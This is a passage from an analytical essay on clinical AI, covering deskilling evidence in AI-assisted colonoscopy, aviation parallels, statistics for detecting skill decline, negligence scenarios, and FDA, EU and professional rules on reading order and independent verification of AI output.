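Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study, attributed part of the fall to over-reliance on AI, according to Fortune (2025). Several other explanations are plausible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the free slots with patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University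 of London suggested that the busier schedule might have tired the doctors. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though habits could change that fast.

The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by separating patients under 60 from the rest. But more of the later patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect detection.

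The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they started highest, as would happen if those centres had been lucky in the first three months. A comparison group of centres without AI would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none.

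Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more benign interpretation. When a tool reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may focus on other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software fails or gives misleading results. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the Polish study understates the problem because it left out sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The Polish team agreed that these lesions take more mental effort to find, and described its study as a source of hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

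After the software arrived, the endoscopists still worked without it in 47% of the colonoscopies analyzed. If AI caused the fall, working unaided on almost half their patients did not prevent it, which is reason to doubt that one AI-off session a week would.

### Newer studies

The later evidence is more reassuring. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at the Japanese hospital for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with AI. Detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates seemed to improve. However, they could have improved over three years for other reasons. The research team also included developers of the software, according to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

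*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced endoscopists, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist had done each colonoscopy.

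The Norwegian and Polish results may be compatible. The Norwegian data don't rule out a fall of nearly five points in the experienced group. The Norwegian endoscopists were also tested after the software was taken away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once AI is gone. If so, a block of unaided work might restore the skill better than alternating days, though nobody has compared the two.

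*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), the largest study, covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the Veterans Health Administration, the hospital system for American veterans, but did not measure unaided skill. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly selected facilities that received computer-aided detection software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities still waiting for it. The researchers say that any loss of skill "remains undetermined". An accompanying editorial, quoted in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), warns that the software could be a crutch for trainees, hiding a lack of skill until the software is removed.

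### Whether practice prevents the loss

Even if the Polish finding is right, it does not show that scheduled practice prevents skill loss. No published trial appears to have tested this. A proper trial would take endoscopists who all use AI, randomly assign half of them to regular sessions without it, and measure everyone's unaided performance some months later.

*Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, a study of surgical training, comes closest to testing whether scheduled practice without AI preserves skill. Trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert would take. They still outperformed a control group in three later sessions without guidance. But the study used those sessions to measure skill and did not test whether the sessions themselves helped preserve it.

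The right kind of practice also depends on what has gone wrong. An experienced endoscopist whose skills have become rusty may only need to work unaided again. A trainee who always had the software on may never have learned the skill, and needs teaching. A doctor who has picked up the software's mistakes needs someone to correct her, because she can keep making them with the software off. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls these problems deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling, respectively.

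Practice without AI can harm some patients, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a department does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the software off for 100 of them. If AI adds four percentage points to detection, about four of those 100 patients go home with an adenoma that it would have helped find. Most adenomas never become cancer, but some do. Suppose also that the software breaks down during 10 colonoscopies a year, and that practice completely prevents a six-point fall in detection without AI. Practice would then prevent a missed adenoma in an average of 0.6 patients a year during those breakdowns.

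On these figures, preparing for breakdowns cannot justify AI-off sessions with real patients. A better argument is that a doctor who stays practised at spotting growths herself also does better with the software on, because she finds ones that it misses. A gain of about 0.4 percentage points across the other 900 colonoscopies would offset the loss from the AI-off sessions. A gain that small may well be achievable, but nobody has measured it.

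### Manual flying in aviation

Airlines faced this problem decades before hospitals did. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco on a clear day, and three passengers died. The pilots had let the speed drop too low, wrongly expecting the automatic throttle to maintain it. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the airline have its pilots fly manually more often, both in training and on ordinary flights.

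In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. The European regulator published similar advice the same year, and the FAA added more detailed guidance in 2022. All of this is advisory, and neither regulator requires airline pilots to fly by hand for a set number of hours on passenger flights.

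Airline pilots do most of their mandatory manual flying practice in simulators. Since 2019, American airline pilots have had to train in several manual tasks, including slow flight, flying with unreliable speed readings, and recovering from a stall. They must also have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, although that rule sets no minimum time for flying with the autopilot off.

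Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and reported in 2016 that recent flying practice predicted their precision better than total experience did. This doesn't prove that practice improved their precision, because pilots with more recent practice may differ in other ways. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots tested in a Boeing 747 simulator had kept their hand-control skills fairly well, but many struggled with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

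Casner's result suggests that practice should target the part of the job that automation has taken over. For an endoscopist, that is probably searching the image rather than steering the camera. It is unknown whether the advice on manual flying has prevented any accidents. In 2016, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was not well positioned to determine even how often airline pilots flew by hand.

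### Detecting one clinician's decline

A hospital that schedules practice will want to know whether it works, and ideally which doctors are losing their skill. The number of colonoscopies needed in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, this gives about 820 procedures in each period, and a slightly more exact version of the formula gives 825.

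An endoscopist who does 300 colonoscopies a year, a fifth of them without AI, does 60 unaided procedures a year and would need almost 14 years to reach 825. If the hospital compared two periods of 60 procedures each, her adenoma detection rate would have to fall from 28.4% to about 9% for the hospital to have the same chance of noticing the drop. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 unaided procedures before the software arrived and 34 after, so their individual results are very weak evidence of whether any one of them got worse.

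Even a well-planned trial can fall short of these numbers. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the formula above gives about 1,370.

The Japanese researchers used a running total (CUSUM) that rises when a doctor does better than expected and falls when she does worse. The editorial on their study calls this method independent of sample size, which overstates what it can do. Suppose the expected rate is 28.4%. Each colonoscopy with an adenoma adds 0.716 to the total, and each one without subtracts 0.284. If the doctor's true rate has dropped to 22.4%, her total will be about 3.6 below zero after 60 procedures, but chance alone typically moves it by about 3.5 in either direction. A running total can reveal a large decline early, but 60 procedures are too few to show a modest one clearly.

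Pooling results across a department is more practical. If 15 endoscopists each perform 60 unaided procedures a year, the department has 900, enough to detect a six-point fall if they all decline by similar amounts. But an average can hide individual declines. Among the six experienced Norwegian endoscopists, three got worse and three got better.

The choice of patients can also distort the figures. In the Polish data, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, and about half the patients were in the older group. If a department reserved its AI-off sessions for lower-risk patients, so that only 30% were 60 or over, the expected detection rate would drop from about 26% to 21% without any loss of skill. Comparisons therefore have to adjust for age and the reason for the colonoscopy.

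Test sets are the best way to assess one person, because every clip can contain a growth that the organisers know about. About 80 clips per round would be enough to detect a fall from finding 80% of growths to 60%, and a doctor could watch them in an afternoon. Each round needs new clips that are as difficult as the last round's. The tests don't measure how thoroughly a doctor exposes the bowel wall, and she will probably concentrate harder on a test than at the end of a long list of patients. A department could use test sets to check individuals, and pooled results from real colonoscopies to check that good test scores are matched by good detection in patients.

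### A lesion missed in an AI-off session

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old man has a colonoscopy at an NHS hospital on a day when the trust has switched off its AI software so that endoscopists can practise without it. A flat growth appears on the video for two seconds, and the endoscopist misses it. Two years later he has bowel cancer in the same place. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this, so the ordinary rules of negligence would apply.

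In a negligence claim against the endoscopist, the court would follow *Penney* and ask what the recording shows and whether a careful endoscopist could have missed it. The fact that the session was for practice would not lower the standard of care. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard for inexperienced junior doctors, and a senior doctor maintaining her skills has even less claim to leniency.

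The new question is whether the trust was negligent to withhold AI. In 2026, a hospital that had never bought the software would have a good defence, because respected doctors disagree about its value. Zhou reports that a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials found detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Yet the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on using the software, because the evidence on cancer and deaths was too uncertain. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a system for three months, saw no benefit and did not keep it. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) reports that a German trial in private practices found similar detection with and without AI.

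Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, go further and suggest that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths. They point out that the Japanese endoscopists found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team gives the numbers as 31 without AI and 16 with it, and argues that undetected differences between the patients are the more likely cause. These cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so a doctor would hardly need software to see them. The team's explanation seems right, but the dispute would still help a hospital show that responsible opinion is divided.

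The patient's lawyers would cite newer evidence in favor of using the software. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a large American analysis of health records in which the rate of bowel cancers appearing between colonoscopies was nearly half that of earlier practice. Other improvements over the same years could explain some of the difference. If better studies confirm the benefit, leaving the software off will become much harder to defend.

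This trust is also in a weaker position than a hospital without the software, because it owns the system, uses it for most patients and switched it off for a reason unrelated to this man's care. Under Bolitho, its experts would have to weigh his extra risk against the benefit to later patients, and they would have no trial showing that benefit. The best comparison is with a trainee who operates under supervision. Hospitals accept a little extra risk so that future patients will have surgeons. The supervisor keeps that risk small, and a session without AI needs a similar safeguard.

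Radiologists can easily practise without AI while their patients still benefit from it, because the software can check the image as soon as the radiologist signs her report, before the patient goes home. A locked first read gives her unaided practice in the same way. In colonoscopy, the hospital could run the recording through the software afterwards, but the patient might then need a second procedure, with another bowel preparation. It would be better for a colleague to watch the software's output on a separate screen during the procedure and speak up before the endoscopist moves on, although this takes extra staff time. The editorial on the Japanese study mentions a trial in which a second observer monitored the AI.

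A later review also creates a new way to be negligent. If the software marks the growth that evening and nobody looks at the result, the trust will have a much weaker legal defence than if it had never run the check.

It is sensible for doctors to practise without AI on low-risk patients, just as pilots practise flying by hand in good weather. A trust could exclude anyone with a positive stool test, worrying symptoms or a strong family history. But doctors who practise only on easy cases may not keep the skill needed for hard ones, so they should also practise on test sets that include difficult growths.

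The patient should know about the session beforehand. The Polish trial had ethical approval to go ahead without individual consent, partly because colonoscopy with and without AI were both routine care. That approval covered a research project in Poland and would not answer an English claim. If the software is in the room and the hospital uses it for most patients, a court could easily decide that having it on was a reasonable alternative, which the trust had to disclose under Montgomery. The explanation can be short:

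> We normally use software that helps the doctor spot growths. It is off today so that the doctor stays in practice. In a large American study, doctors found growths in about 4 more patients in every 100 when the software was available. You can have it on if you prefer.

Some patients will ask for the software, and the hospital should switch it on without argument.

The man must still prove causation. Experts can run the recording through the version of the software the hospital had at the time. If the software clearly marks the growth, he has most of the proof he needs, because an endoscopist who saw the mark would probably have looked again. If it marks nothing, his claim over switching it off fails, however well the software performs on average.

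The trust should bear most of the responsibility for the session, under its own duty to the patient. Some American states also allow claims against a hospital for its own failures, as the Pennsylvania Supreme Court did in Thompson v. Nason Hospital (1991). A written policy should specify which patients are eligible, who checks the software's output and when the endoscopist must switch it back on. Without such a policy, a doctor who chooses to turn the software off would have to justify the decision herself.

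A hospital that never schedules practice could face the opposite claim, that it let its doctors' skills decline. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told Science Media Centre that doctors used to AI might perform worse than they originally did if a cyber-attack made it unavailable. A patient harmed during such an outage could bring this claim, but would have to prove that practice would have preserved the doctors' skills. The lack of a trial on that question would then count against the patient instead of the hospital.

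## Device labels and intended-use limits

The maker of AI software usually decides whether professionals should see its output before or after forming their own view, though hospitals later choose when to switch the software off. The maker states this order in the device's label, which in device law includes the instructions for use. The maker can therefore use the label to call for an unaided first read in every hospital that buys the software, or to let professionals skip that read.

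### How authorisation assigns a role

In the United States, makers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI that reads medical images. The FDA judges each product for a stated intended use, and the maker has to test it in that role. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on images, describes different tests for different uses. If the software is for use after the radiologist's own reading, the test readers interpret each image alone, then see the marks and can revise their answers. If radiologists may look at the marks at any time, the test readers interpret each image once with the software and once without, in sessions at least four weeks apart. The first kind of test provides little evidence about how radiologists perform when the marks are visible from the start.

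A 2020 regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the label of such software to include "a detailed description of the intended reading protocol" and of the training that users need.

| Role | When the professional sees the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | After she has finished her own reading | Second Look, for mammograms (2002) |
| Concurrent reader | At any time while she reads | PowerLook Tomo Detection, for 3D mammograms (2017) |
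| Triage | Before she reads, as an alert or a change in the queue | Software that looks for blocked brain arteries |
| Autonomous | No specialist has to read the image | IDx-DR, for diabetic eye disease (2018) |

The FDA uses "second reader" differently from breast screening programmes. In the FDA's sense, one radiologist reads the image, looks at the software's marks and then decides again, so nobody arbitrates.

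Triage software only changes the order in which radiologists read scans. FDA warned that doctors might not know this in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter about software that detects blocked brain arteries. The software cannot rule out a blockage, and a radiologist still has to interpret every scan, flagged or not. American rules also prohibit triage software from marking a location on the original image, so a product that outlined a bleed on a head scan would need a different authorisation. A hospital that wants both triage and an unaided first read would have to send the alert to someone other than the radiologist.

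IDx-DR was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA authorised. A nurse in a general practice can photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year. Its maker carries malpractice insurance for the system and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. Accepting liability is easier to justify for IDx-DR than for software used as a second reader, because no radiologist or eye specialist was supposed to catch its errors.

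### From reading first to reading alongside

Second Look's label gives a clear read-first instruction. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002), the software brings suspicious areas to the radiologist's attention "after the initial reading has been completed". The radiologist examines the films in the usual way and decides whether the woman needs more tests before turning to a paper printout of the software's marks. She then looks again at the marked places on the films. If there are no marks, she doesn't need to look again.

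The FDA concluded that the risk of missing a lesion was no higher than without the software "when Second Look is used as labeled". The reasoning is sound if radiologists follow the label, because the marks can add to what a radiologist found but give her no reason to dismiss it. In a test on 3,946 mammograms, ten radiologists recommended more tests for 657 women before seeing the marks and 677 afterwards.

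For years, some device labels specified that clinicians should read the images before consulting the software. The FDA approved AccuDetect, a mammography product, in 2013 for review "after completing an initial read", according to Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*, a regulatory consultancy's copy of the FDA record. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, an overview of American radiology rules, notes that the agency authorised QuantX as a second reader for breast MRI in 2017.

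That year the FDA also approved PowerLook Tomo Detection, "intended to be used concurrently by radiologists while reading" 3D mammograms. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) notes that no other concurrent detection software for mammography existed. A 3D mammogram has many image slices and takes longer to read than an ordinary one, so a product that saved time was easier to sell.

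The maker's main study of PowerLook, with 20 radiologists and 240 cases, had to show that the software made reading faster, but not that it improved accuracy. Accuracy could fall by up to 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The FDA also warned that PowerLook might increase the number of missed cancers, a risk it had ruled out for Second Look when used as labelled. PowerLook does not detect calcium deposits, so the radiologist still has to review the whole set of images, even though she is supposed to finish sooner. Later products such as MammoScreen, described by Innolitics, also allow concurrent use.

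It's uncertain how much protection patients lost. The experiments on reading order showed little sign that a first read strongly protects against wrong AI output. The old labels also didn't guarantee good results in practice. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on more than 600,000 American mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when the software's labels told radiologists to read the images before seeing its output. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without detection software found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without.

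If they had all followed the label and searched as carefully as usual, the software should not have lowered that figure. Perhaps some looked at the marks first, or relied on the software to catch what they missed. The women and clinics in the two groups may also have differed. A label can address only the first of these explanations, and the study cannot show which is right.

### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

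Some software needs no FDA authorisation because a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes it from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026, is the current guidance on this exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire or analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
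3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The first criterion excludes all the image-reading software in this account, but it still affects how makers design products for radiologists. In one of the FDA's examples, software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a proposed diagnosis. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this software, but would if it analysed the image itself. A maker that wants to avoid FDA oversight therefore has a reason to build a tool that works from written findings, which requires the radiologist to read the scan first.

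The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the data the software uses, and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also warn the doctor about missing or unexpected data for her patient.

The agency's examples show how demanding this can be. A tool that ranks cancer drugs can qualify for the exemption if it identifies the studies behind the ranking, summarises how strong each one is and shows which ones best match the patient. A tool that ranks depression treatments fails because it does not provide the full studies or show which ones best match the patient. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases, fails because the doctor can't tell which parts of the patient's record it used or what most influenced its advice. A bare risk score of 0.72 would fail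 for the same reason. Tools that fail are subject to FDA oversight, so makers have a commercial reason to show their evidence.

Software that supports urgent decisions does not qualify for exemption from FDA oversight, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. For example, software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is subject to oversight, while software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt. National Law Review reports that the FDA now considers time pressure mainly under the fourth criterion. It previously used the third. The change makes sense, since the fourth criterion concerns whether the professional can review the basis for the advice.

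The 2026 revision also relaxed one safeguard by allowing software that gives a single recommendation to avoid enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In the 2022 version, the FDA had warned that a single answer invites more automation bias than a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

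### When nobody reviews the basis

The exemption depends on whether a doctor could review the basis for a recommendation, but makers do not normally have to show that doctors actually do. A maker can decide that its software qualifies without applying to the FDA, and can put much of the explanation in labelling that a doctor may never open during a clinic. The FDA accepts that makers may need usability testing only "in some cases". A doctor with forty patients to see that day may have as little time to read a clinical study as a doctor in an emergency, but her decisions do not count as time-critical.

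Language models make this problem worse. A model can give a fluent reason and several references for any recommendation, even a wrong one, and the reason may not reflect how the model produced the recommendation. In the experiment on rare blood disorders, physicians did no better after they saw the reasoning behind a model's biased answer.

A better test would measure whether the explanation helps. A maker could give doctors 100 wrong recommendations, 50 with the basis shown and 50 without. If doctors rejected 16 of the 50 with the basis and 15 of the 50 without it, they would technically have been able to review the basis, but showing it would have done almost nothing to protect patients. The test should also include correct recommendations, because an explanation that made doctors reject everything would not help either.

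### Intended purpose and human oversight in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states in the label, the instructions, the clinical evaluation, and promotional and sales material. A manufacturer can't label software for use after a radiologist's first read of the image and then sell it with a brochure about how quickly radiologists work with its marks on screen. To make that claim, the manufacturer needs evidence for that use.

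Europe has no equivalent of the American exemption from device regulation for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its advice. In Snitem v Philips France (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. By contrast, the FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of software that can be exempt. European makers therefore cannot avoid device regulation by explaining their software's advice, although they may still have to explain it to meet safety rules.

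Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes most AI medical devices. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output, disregard or override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

Article 14 does not require professionals to form their own view before they see the AI's output. A radiologist who knows about automation bias, has an override button and always looks at the AI's marks first could satisfy it. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The article has no similar requirement for a cancer diagnosis.

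Article 26 may matter more for reading order because it requires organisations that use high-risk AI to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that told its radiologists to use a read-first product concurrently would probably breach the duty to follow the instructions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

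The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, gives hospitals more time to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, and those for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design, so some hospitals could use older software for years without these duties. The Act does not apply to an NHS hospital treating patients in England.

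### What a label can enforce

In the United States, a device's label restricts the maker much more than the doctor. The FDA can act against a company that promotes a use the agency has not authorised, but federal law bars the agency from interfering with a doctor's decision to use a legally marketed device on her patient. BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software used for patients with intracranial occlusions* notes that clinicians are still free to go beyond the labelled use.

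One good reason for that freedom is that a children's hospital may have no software authorised for a rare condition, and an adult product could be better than nothing. That reason doesn't apply to a radiologist who looks at the software's marks first to save time, because the software already has an authorised use for her patient.

Training could help, but people forget it. When the FDA moved this type of software to a lower-risk class in 2020, a commenter asked it to require periodic retraining on the labelled reading protocol, according to the Federal Register (2020). The final regulation requires labels to describe training but does not require retraining.

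Software can enforce a reading order that radiologists might not follow if it appears only on the device label. With Second Look, an operator put the printout in the patient's folder before the radiologist opened it, and nothing prevented her from looking at the printout before the images. A modern workstation can hide the device's marks until she has locked her first read. The FDA could ask for such a lock whenever a maker's evidence of safety depends on radiologists reading the images before they see the marks. A radiologist could still enter a token answer in two seconds, but the lock would keep her from looking at the marks first without realizing it.

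If hospitals buy AI to save time, makers have little reason to add a lock that hides the AI's marks until the radiologist has read the image. A hospital can create its own lock by configuring the display, and its purchase contract should require the vendor to support that setting. The hospital can do this even with a product labeled for concurrent use, because a label that permits radiologists to see the marks at any time doesn't stop them from reading the image first.

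### How courts treat departures from a label

Most American cases on how a label affects the standard of care involve drugs. In Ramon v. Farr (1989), an obstetrician had used an anaesthetic during labour in a way that its package insert did not recommend. The Utah Supreme Court took the more common approach, holding that an insert does not set the standard of care by itself but that a jury can consider it along with expert evidence. Minnesota went further in Mulder v. Parke Davis (1970). Under that decision, an unexplained departure from a manufacturer's clear instructions can be enough to establish a doctor's negligence, provided that expert evidence links the departure to the injury.

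The Utah approach suits AI better because a label reflects the use that a company chose to test, often several years ago, and responsible doctors may have learned more since then. Minnesota's rule puts more pressure on doctors to explain a departure from the label, which seems fair when the instruction is as simple as reading the image before looking at the AI's marks.

An English court would probably treat the label as evidence under the Bolam–Bolitho test. Saving time would be a weak reason for departing from the label if nobody had checked how many cancers the faster method missed. No court in either country appears to have ruled on a departure from an AI reading protocol.

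Following the label does not prove that a doctor was careful. A radiologist who uses a concurrent product exactly as its label allows can still be negligent if she doesn't look at the rest of the image.

### A second-reader device used first

In a hypothetical case, a 54-year-old woman has a mammogram at a clinic in Utah. The clinic's software has the same read-first label as Second Look, but the workstation shows the software's marks as soon as the radiologist opens a mammogram. The software marks nothing on hers. The radiologist glances at the images and reports them as normal after 15 seconds. Fourteen months later, the woman has cancer in her left breast, and the old mammogram shows a small, irregular mass in the same place.

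The radiologist might cite the instruction that she need not look again if there are no marks, but it applies only after a full reading, and the clinic's log shows the marks were already on her screen. Her better argument is that many radiologists use software concurrently and that the FDA has authorised newer products for concurrent use. The patient's expert would answer that makers tested those products for that use, whereas the maker of this one tested it only for use after a first read. The newer products' labels also require a complete review of the images, which she did not do.

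The expert could explain why the order matters with a simple calculation. In one of Second Look's tests, the software marked 791 of 930 known cancers, or 85%. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of cancers on her own, her misses are unrelated to the software's, and a mark alerts her to half of the cancers she would otherwise overlook.

| How she uses the software | Found without help from a mark | Found because of a mark | Total per 1,000 cancers |
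|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| After a full reading | 800 | 85 | 885 |
| First, then looks only at marked areas | 680 | 85 | 765 |

In the last row, she misses 120 cancers that the software did not mark but that she would have found on her own. Compared with reading alone, she finds more cancers if she uses the software as labelled and fewer if she relies on its marks to decide where to look.

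This would help the patient prove breach, but the court still has to consider this particular mammogram. If the mass was so faint that most careful radiologists would have missed it, the radiologist's use of the software probably made no difference. The patient could ask several radiologists who don't know the outcome to read the old mammogram, mixed in with others. If seven out of ten find the mass and recommend more tests, she has good evidence that a proper first read would have found it, but if only three do, she will probably lose.

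Readers have to identify the site of the later cancer. When Second Look's maker tested the software on missed cancers, three radiologists independently reviewed 377 mammograms that clinics had originally reported as normal or benign. At least one radiologist recommended more tests for 313 of the women, but only 177 of those cases included a finding at the site of the later cancer. Readers in such a review may also be more suspicious than usual because they know there is a reason for it. The patient also has to prove that treatment 14 months earlier would have improved her outcome.

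The clinic may share the blame because it chose a display setting that contradicted the label.

The maker would argue that the radiologist ignored a clear instruction on the label. That argument would be weaker if the maker had switched the marks on by default, or if its salesperson had shown the clinic how to read them first. The patient's chances against the maker would also depend on how the FDA authorised the device. Second Look went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims about the safety of devices approved this way. Since the FDA's 2020 change, makers of similar software can usually get clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing product. Under Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), they have much less protection from such claims, so the patient would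 have a better chance against the maker of a newer product than against Second Look's maker.

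## Professional rules that require independent verification

Professional rules apply to the person who uses the software, while a device label mostly restricts the company that makes it. A regulator or court can punish a professional who breaks these rules. Some rules require her to check every output. Others let her decide how much to check based on the risk, require her to understand the tool, or simply hold her responsible for the result.

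### Rules that require a check every time

The strictest English rule comes from R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey (2025), in which a barrister's written argument in a housing dispute cited five cases that did not exist. The High Court heard it together with a claim for about £90 million against two banks, in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client in the bank claim had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

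The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or file anything in court. These sources include the National Archives' database of judgments and the databases of established legal publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else, as the solicitor had. The court chose not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister, who denied using AI for the document, although it could have done so. It referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators.

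Since December 2023, at least one American federal court, the Eastern District of Texas, has required lawyers who use AI to "review and verify any computer-generated content", which includes the argument as well as the citations. Other federal courts can rely on an older rule under which a lawyer who signs a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a New York judge used that rule to fine two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over invented cases.

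The nearest medical equivalent is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the American boards that license and discipline doctors. Delegates from its 70 member boards adopted the policy in April 2024 (FSMB, 2024). Under the policy, "failure to apply human judgement to any output of AI is a violation" of a doctor's professional duties. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document why and be ready to defend the decision.

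The policy sounds as strict as *Ayinde*, but it is much harder to tell whether a doctor has complied. A lawyer has either looked up the case or not, whereas a radiologist can glance at the software's box for two seconds, agree with it, and claim to have applied her judgment.

The policy is also only advisory. Kristi Kung, a health lawyer quoted in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024), explains that each state can adopt all, part or none of it.

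### Rules that adjust checking to the risk

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adapted for their own lawyers, took a more flexible approach in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. How much a lawyer must independently verify depends on the tool and the task. If she wants AI to summarise a large set of contracts, for example, she may not have to read them all. She can read a smaller set herself, compare it with the AI's summaries and rely on the tool for the rest if those summaries are accurate. Before filing a court document, however, she must review the AI's analysis and citations.

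The opinion does not specify how many contracts she should read. If she finds no errors in n randomly chosen summaries, she can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Twenty error-free summaries would show only that the rate is probably below about 15%. She would need about 300 to be reasonably sure that it is below 1%, and the result would apply only to similar contracts and the same version of the tool. Testing that many would save little work on a set of 400 contracts but a great deal on a set of 10,000.

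The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which regulates surveyors in Britain and many other countries, has applied a binding standard on responsible AI use since 9 March 2026. It covers AI that has a material effect on the service a client receives. Surveyors must use their professional judgment to assess whether an output is reliable enough for its purpose, and record their assumptions, concerns and conclusion in writing. If a system produces too many outputs to assess individually, the firm can check random samples. Firms must also keep a risk register and tell clients in advance when they will use AI for their work.

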